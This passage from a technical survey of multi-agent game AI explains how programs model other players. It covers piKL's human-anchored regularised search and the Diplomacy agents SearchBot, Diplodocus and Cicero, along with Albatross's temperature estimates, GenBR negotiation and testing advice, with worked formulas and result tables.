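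In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) put these updates inside a tree search, so the program can also account for what it will learn from later moves. They tested it on grids where each agent heads for a goal that the others don't know. The planner treats each empty cell as a possible goal for every other agent, which gives 85 types per agent on a 12×12 map. The table shows the average number of steps the planner needed with three other agents on that map. A collision counts as 48 steps.

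| Planner | Others head for their goals | Others sometimes chase the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 13.40 | 20.89 |
| Cautious | 13.53 | 11.43 |
| Cautious, but goes round agents that have stopped | 8.44 | 11.76 |
| Tree search with beliefs | 8.26 | 13.65 |

The cautious planner rules out any move that could cause a collision on the next step, whatever the other players do, so it is a one-step version of paranoid search. Tree search did much better than this planner when the other players behaved roughly as its model assumed, but worse when they sometimes gave chase. The model's list of player types did not include a chaser, and Bayes' rule can only shift belief among the types on the list.

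Most of the cautious planner's disadvantage came from getting stuck behind agents that had stopped. Adding one rule fixed this and brought the planner almost level with tree search. With 19 other agents on a larger map, the full tree search was too slow to run. There, the cautious planner with the extra rule needed 35.5 steps on average, compared with 56.0 for the better of two MCTS planners. A model of the other players is therefore worth comparing with a simple safe rule before building a large system around it.

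### piKL: staying close to human play

Human players are hard to cover with a list of types, but many games have records of how people play. A network can learn from these records to predict the human move in each position. The result is an imitation policy, which is usually weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that a chess network trained on players rated 1900–1999 plays clearly below that level except in very fast games. Adding unregularised search makes a program stronger but makes its play less like that of humans.

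Jacob and colleagues combined the two in a method called piKL. It chooses a policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and τ is the imitation policy, called the anchor. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from human play.

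To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each π(a) equal to the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This gives Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) = constant, and therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose between two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but the moves are worth 1 and 2.

| λ | Probability of the usual move | Probability of the better move |
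|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With λ = 1, always playing the better move would earn 2 with a penalty of 2.30, and copying people would earn 1.10 with no penalty. The policy in the table earns 1.23 with a penalty of 0.07, and its net score of 1.16 is higher than either of theirs. The two moves become equally likely when λ is about 0.46. The right λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, the policy will never play it, whatever the value of λ.

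When players choose simultaneously, Q depends on what the others do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round it calculates every player's Q against the others' current policies, applies the formula, and averages the result into that player's running policy. The averages converge to an equilibrium of a modified game that subtracts the penalty from each player's reward.

The anchor can help select an equilibrium. In MacQueen and Wright's coordination game, where a match pays each player 1, suppose again that 70% of people choose a. With λ = 1, the modified game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose a 81% of the time. Separately built programs would therefore settle on the same convention as most people. With λ = 0.1, the game also has a stable equilibrium in which both players almost always choose b. A search that starts from the human policy still ends up at a, but the penalty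 alone no longer rules out b.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the penalty weakens the minimax guarantee. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to λ.

#### Human priors in AlphaZero's own search

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use AlphaZero's existing search. Grill and colleagues had shown that its visit counts approximately maximise value minus a penalty for moving away from the network's priors. Replacing those priors with those of a network trained on human games makes this search a model of human play, with the exploration constant c taking the place of λ.

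With 50 simulations per move, this search predicted human moves slightly better than the network alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900–1999, from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100–1199, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The larger improvement for stronger chess players fits the idea that they plan further ahead. Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings it beat the network alone in more than 90% of games while still predicting human moves better. When c was too small, it predicted human moves less accurately than the network because it moved too far from human play.

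### SearchBot: one turn of search on top of human data

The largest tests of the same idea have been in Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which an equal share of the score is 14.3%. DORA did poorly there among human-like players.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built SearchBot before piKL existed. They trained a policy network and a value network on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, and used only the moves of players with above-average ratings to train the policy. On each turn, SearchBot does the following:

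1. It takes the orders that the policy network considers most likely for each player, usually five times as many candidates as the player has units.
2. It treats the choice among these candidates as a one-turn game. To score a combination, it usually lets the human-trained policy play everyone for two or three more rounds of movement, then applies the value network.
3. It runs regret matching, a no-regret algorithm, to approximate an equilibrium of the one-turn game, and plays its own part.

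The short continuation resembles AlphaGo's rollouts. Adding one turn of search raised the human-trained policy's score against six copies of DipNet from 20.2% to 51.1%.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, scored 26.6% with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players. This is strong evidence that search can help in a game with cooperation, as long as the policy and values it builds on are learned from human games.

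Gray and colleagues also tried a program that assumes everyone else will follow the human-trained policy exactly and plays the best reply. Against six copies of that policy, where the assumption is true, the program scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But the program scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the program. A best reply gains the most from an accurate model, but unlike SearchBot's equilibrium search, it doesn't allow for opponents who also look for better moves.

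To see what happens when players adapt, Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the programs. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program. Over 35 games per program, the experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the human-trained policy and 5.7% against SearchBot.

A trained adversary did better, though against an easier opponent. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for training, so Gray and colleagues trained a network to imitate it. The adversary scored at least 42% against six copies of this network. SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit, but we can't tell from this experiment how much harder.

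### Diplodocus: self-play with an anchor

SearchBot never trains on its own games, so its value network learns only how positions turn out when people play them. Diplodocus adds self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes its training as DORA's loop with piKL in place of the ordinary equilibrium search. piKL's anchor policy comes from human games and stays fixed throughout training, so it keeps pulling the learned policy towards human play.

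When Diplodocus searches during a match, it draws each simulated player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to represent different types of player. If an action is worth an extra percentage point of the final score, a player with λ = 0.1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to choose it, relative to the anchor. The factor is 2.7 for λ = 0.01 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.001. Diplodocus itself plays with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts a mixture of cautious imitators and strong planners but hardly imitates anyone. On the first turn it uses larger values, which make its openings more varied and more like those that people play.

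In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Each program played 50 games.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, larger λ in training | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, wider range of λ in training | 26% | 4 points |
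| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 3 points |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. The standard errors are too large to conclude that they are better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. The evidence that they are better than BRBot is stronger in games among programs, where the Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 percentage point.

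The games among programs also included a version of DORA that started from human games and then trained by ordinary self-play. It scored 15%, against 13% for DORA itself. Starting from human play, as AlphaGo did, was therefore not enough, because later training could still move the program away from human conventions. For the same reason, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also keeps the anchor fixed in Hanabi. It uses different values of λ to imitate players of different skill, then trains a partner to play with them while keeping that partner close to human play.

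### Cicero: planning with messages

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn and can break any promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, a program for this version. They had records of 125,261 games, about 40,000 of them with messages. Cicero plans a turn in five steps:

1. A network trained on human games predicts orders from the board and the messages so far. These predictions are the anchor.
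2. Cicero runs piKL separately for itself and each of the other players, using the messages that the two have exchanged. A rival's predicted orders then don't depend on plans the rival hasn't heard about.
3. It samples 1,000 combinations of the others' orders and adjusts their weights, because players may have coordinated in conversations that Cicero didn't see.
4. It chooses its own orders a to maximise u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is their expected value and λ is 0.003.
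5. A language model turns the planned orders into messages. Filters then remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

The λ in step 4 is smaller than the one Cicero uses to predict the other players. If people would choose one set of orders 50 times less often than another, Cicero picks the rarer set over the other only if it is worth at least 1.2 percentage points more.

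A promise changes the anchor, but piKL also takes into account what the other player would gain by breaking it. Cicero has no separate test for lies during play. In one example, Cicero proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and began moving its own armies away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defences in place. In a third reply, England asked Cicero to leave two territories undefended as part of the deal, and Cicero refused because this would have made it too vulnerable.

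Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8% compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This is good evidence that search and human data can work together even when players negotiate in ordinary language. But turns lasted only five minutes, and the players did not know that one of them was a program, so they had no reason to look for its habits. Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that Cicero considers only how its messages will affect the current turn, not how they might help or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

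### What the Diplomacy programs keep from AlphaZero

All three programs still search before they act, using networks to suggest moves and estimate values. They drop the single value whose sign flips between players, and they replace the deep tree with an equilibrium calculation for one turn. Ordinary MCTS is unsound here because players move simultaneously.

| Part of AlphaZero | SearchBot | Diplodocus | Cicero |
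|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested moves | From human games | From self-play near human play | From human games and messages |
| Value estimates | From human games, one per player | From self-play near human play, one per player | From self-play near human play, one per player |
| Search | Regret matching | piKL with several values of λ | piKL with messages |
| Self-play training | None | With a fixed human anchor | With a fixed human anchor |

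Unlike AlphaZero, none of the three learns from the rules alone. They also need a large collection of human games, so they lose AlphaZero's main practical advantage.

### Estimating how rational the others are

Albatross, by Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, avoids the need for human games by describing each of the other players with a single number. This number, the temperature t, measures how reliably a player picks good actions:

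π(a) ∝ exp(t · u(a))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a player with t = 0 chooses the better one half the time, one with t = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with t = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. This is piKL with an anchor that gives every action the same probability and with λ = 1/t.

Albatross trains two networks in sequence. The first, a "proxy" network, learns how players would behave at each temperature if they all had the same one. Its training replaces MCTS with a fixed-depth search. At each position, the search solves the table of joint actions for an equilibrium in which every player follows the formula above, then backs up the resulting payoffs. The second, a "response" network, learns to play well with the proxy at any temperature.

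During a game, Albatross estimates the temperature that best fits a player's moves so far. If the player has picked an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 in 15 of 20 choices, the estimate is log(15/5), or about 1.1.

In Battlesnake, a game for up to four players, Albatross exploited weak agents that an AlphaZero-style program failed to exploit. In Overcooked, it scored 37.6% more than the previous best method. Its partner was a network that imitated human players, so the result does not show how well people would do with it.

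A temperature describes how often someone makes mistakes, but not which convention they follow. In MacQueen and Wright's game, two skilled players who prefer different letters could have the same temperature, and Albatross would need other information to tell them apart.

### Search for negotiation

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes GenBR, which trains a best response to a mixture of opponent policies. For each training game, GenBR draws the opponents' policies from the mixture, uses them to select the opponents' moves, and searches only on its own turns. As in AlphaZero, the search results train a policy network and the final payoffs train a value network. A third network learns to generate the hidden part of the game from what the player can see, so that the search can use complete game states.

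The opponent mixture has to contain players worth preparing for. In a negotiation, one way to choose the mixture is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Suppose no deal gives both players 0, and the possible deals are worth (9, 3), (6, 5) and (3, 7). The products are 27, 30 and 21, so the solution is (6, 5), although (9, 3) has the highest total. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product, so it doesn't change the choice, as it can under the egalitarian and fairness aims.

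Agents using the method also negotiated with people over how to divide a set of items. Pairs of one agent and one person achieved about the same total payoff as pairs of people. Total payoff is a useful measure because an agent could raise its own score by taking more from its partner, without finding better deals.

### Language-model agents

Richelieu, a Diplomacy agent from 2024, uses a language model for both planning and messages. According to Drabent's lecture slides, *Beyond Zero-Sum*, it plays games, reviews its records to find what went wrong, and stores the lessons in a memory that it consults later. It doesn't need a collection of human Diplomacy games, though its language model was trained on human text.

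Richelieu's win rate was only about 0.7% higher than Cicero's, and Drabent notes that nobody tested Richelieu against people. Beating Cicero is also a different task from working with human allies, as DORA's results showed. A useful next test would be to enter both programs in anonymous games with people and compare their scores.

### Choosing the data, the trust and the test

The best data come from the people the program will play with. If they are beginners, a model of experts will predict too few mistakes, and the program may play too defensively. Records from one website or one rule set may also include conventions that other players don't share. If no records exist, a designer can list player types or estimate temperatures, but should then also test the program with some players who fit neither description. If the types are known but their probabilities are not, soft-max^n can still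 account for the choices those types might make.

The designer then needs to decide how far to trust the model, and there are good reasons to set λ separately for predicting others and for choosing the program's own moves. The λ for predicting others should be the value that best predicts human moves in games held back from training. The λ for the program's own moves can be smaller, as in Diplodocus and Cicero, because the program aims to respond well to people, not to copy them. A full best response is risky when the imitation policy blunders more than people do, because the program will count on mistakes that people don't make.

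People will also change how they play once they know the program. If many of them start copying it, the old records will no longer describe the players it meets. The methods in this section predict what others will do now, while opponent shaping tries to predict what they will learn. A designer can at least let experts play the program repeatedly, train an adversary against it, and collect new games to update the anchor. Gray and colleagues' 35 games with experts can reveal weaknesses that two people could find, but not the effects of a change in how a whole community plays.

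The program succeeds if it averages more than an equal share of the score with the intended players, or more than the program it replaces. Self-play scores don't measure this. Prediction accuracy on human games helps to find faults in the model, but a program can predict people well and still respond badly. The test also needs enough games. In the Diplodocus tournament, each program played 50 games, and the standard error of its average score was about 4 points. For a true difference of 4 points, such as 27% against 23%, to be twice its standard error, each program would have to play about 400 games.
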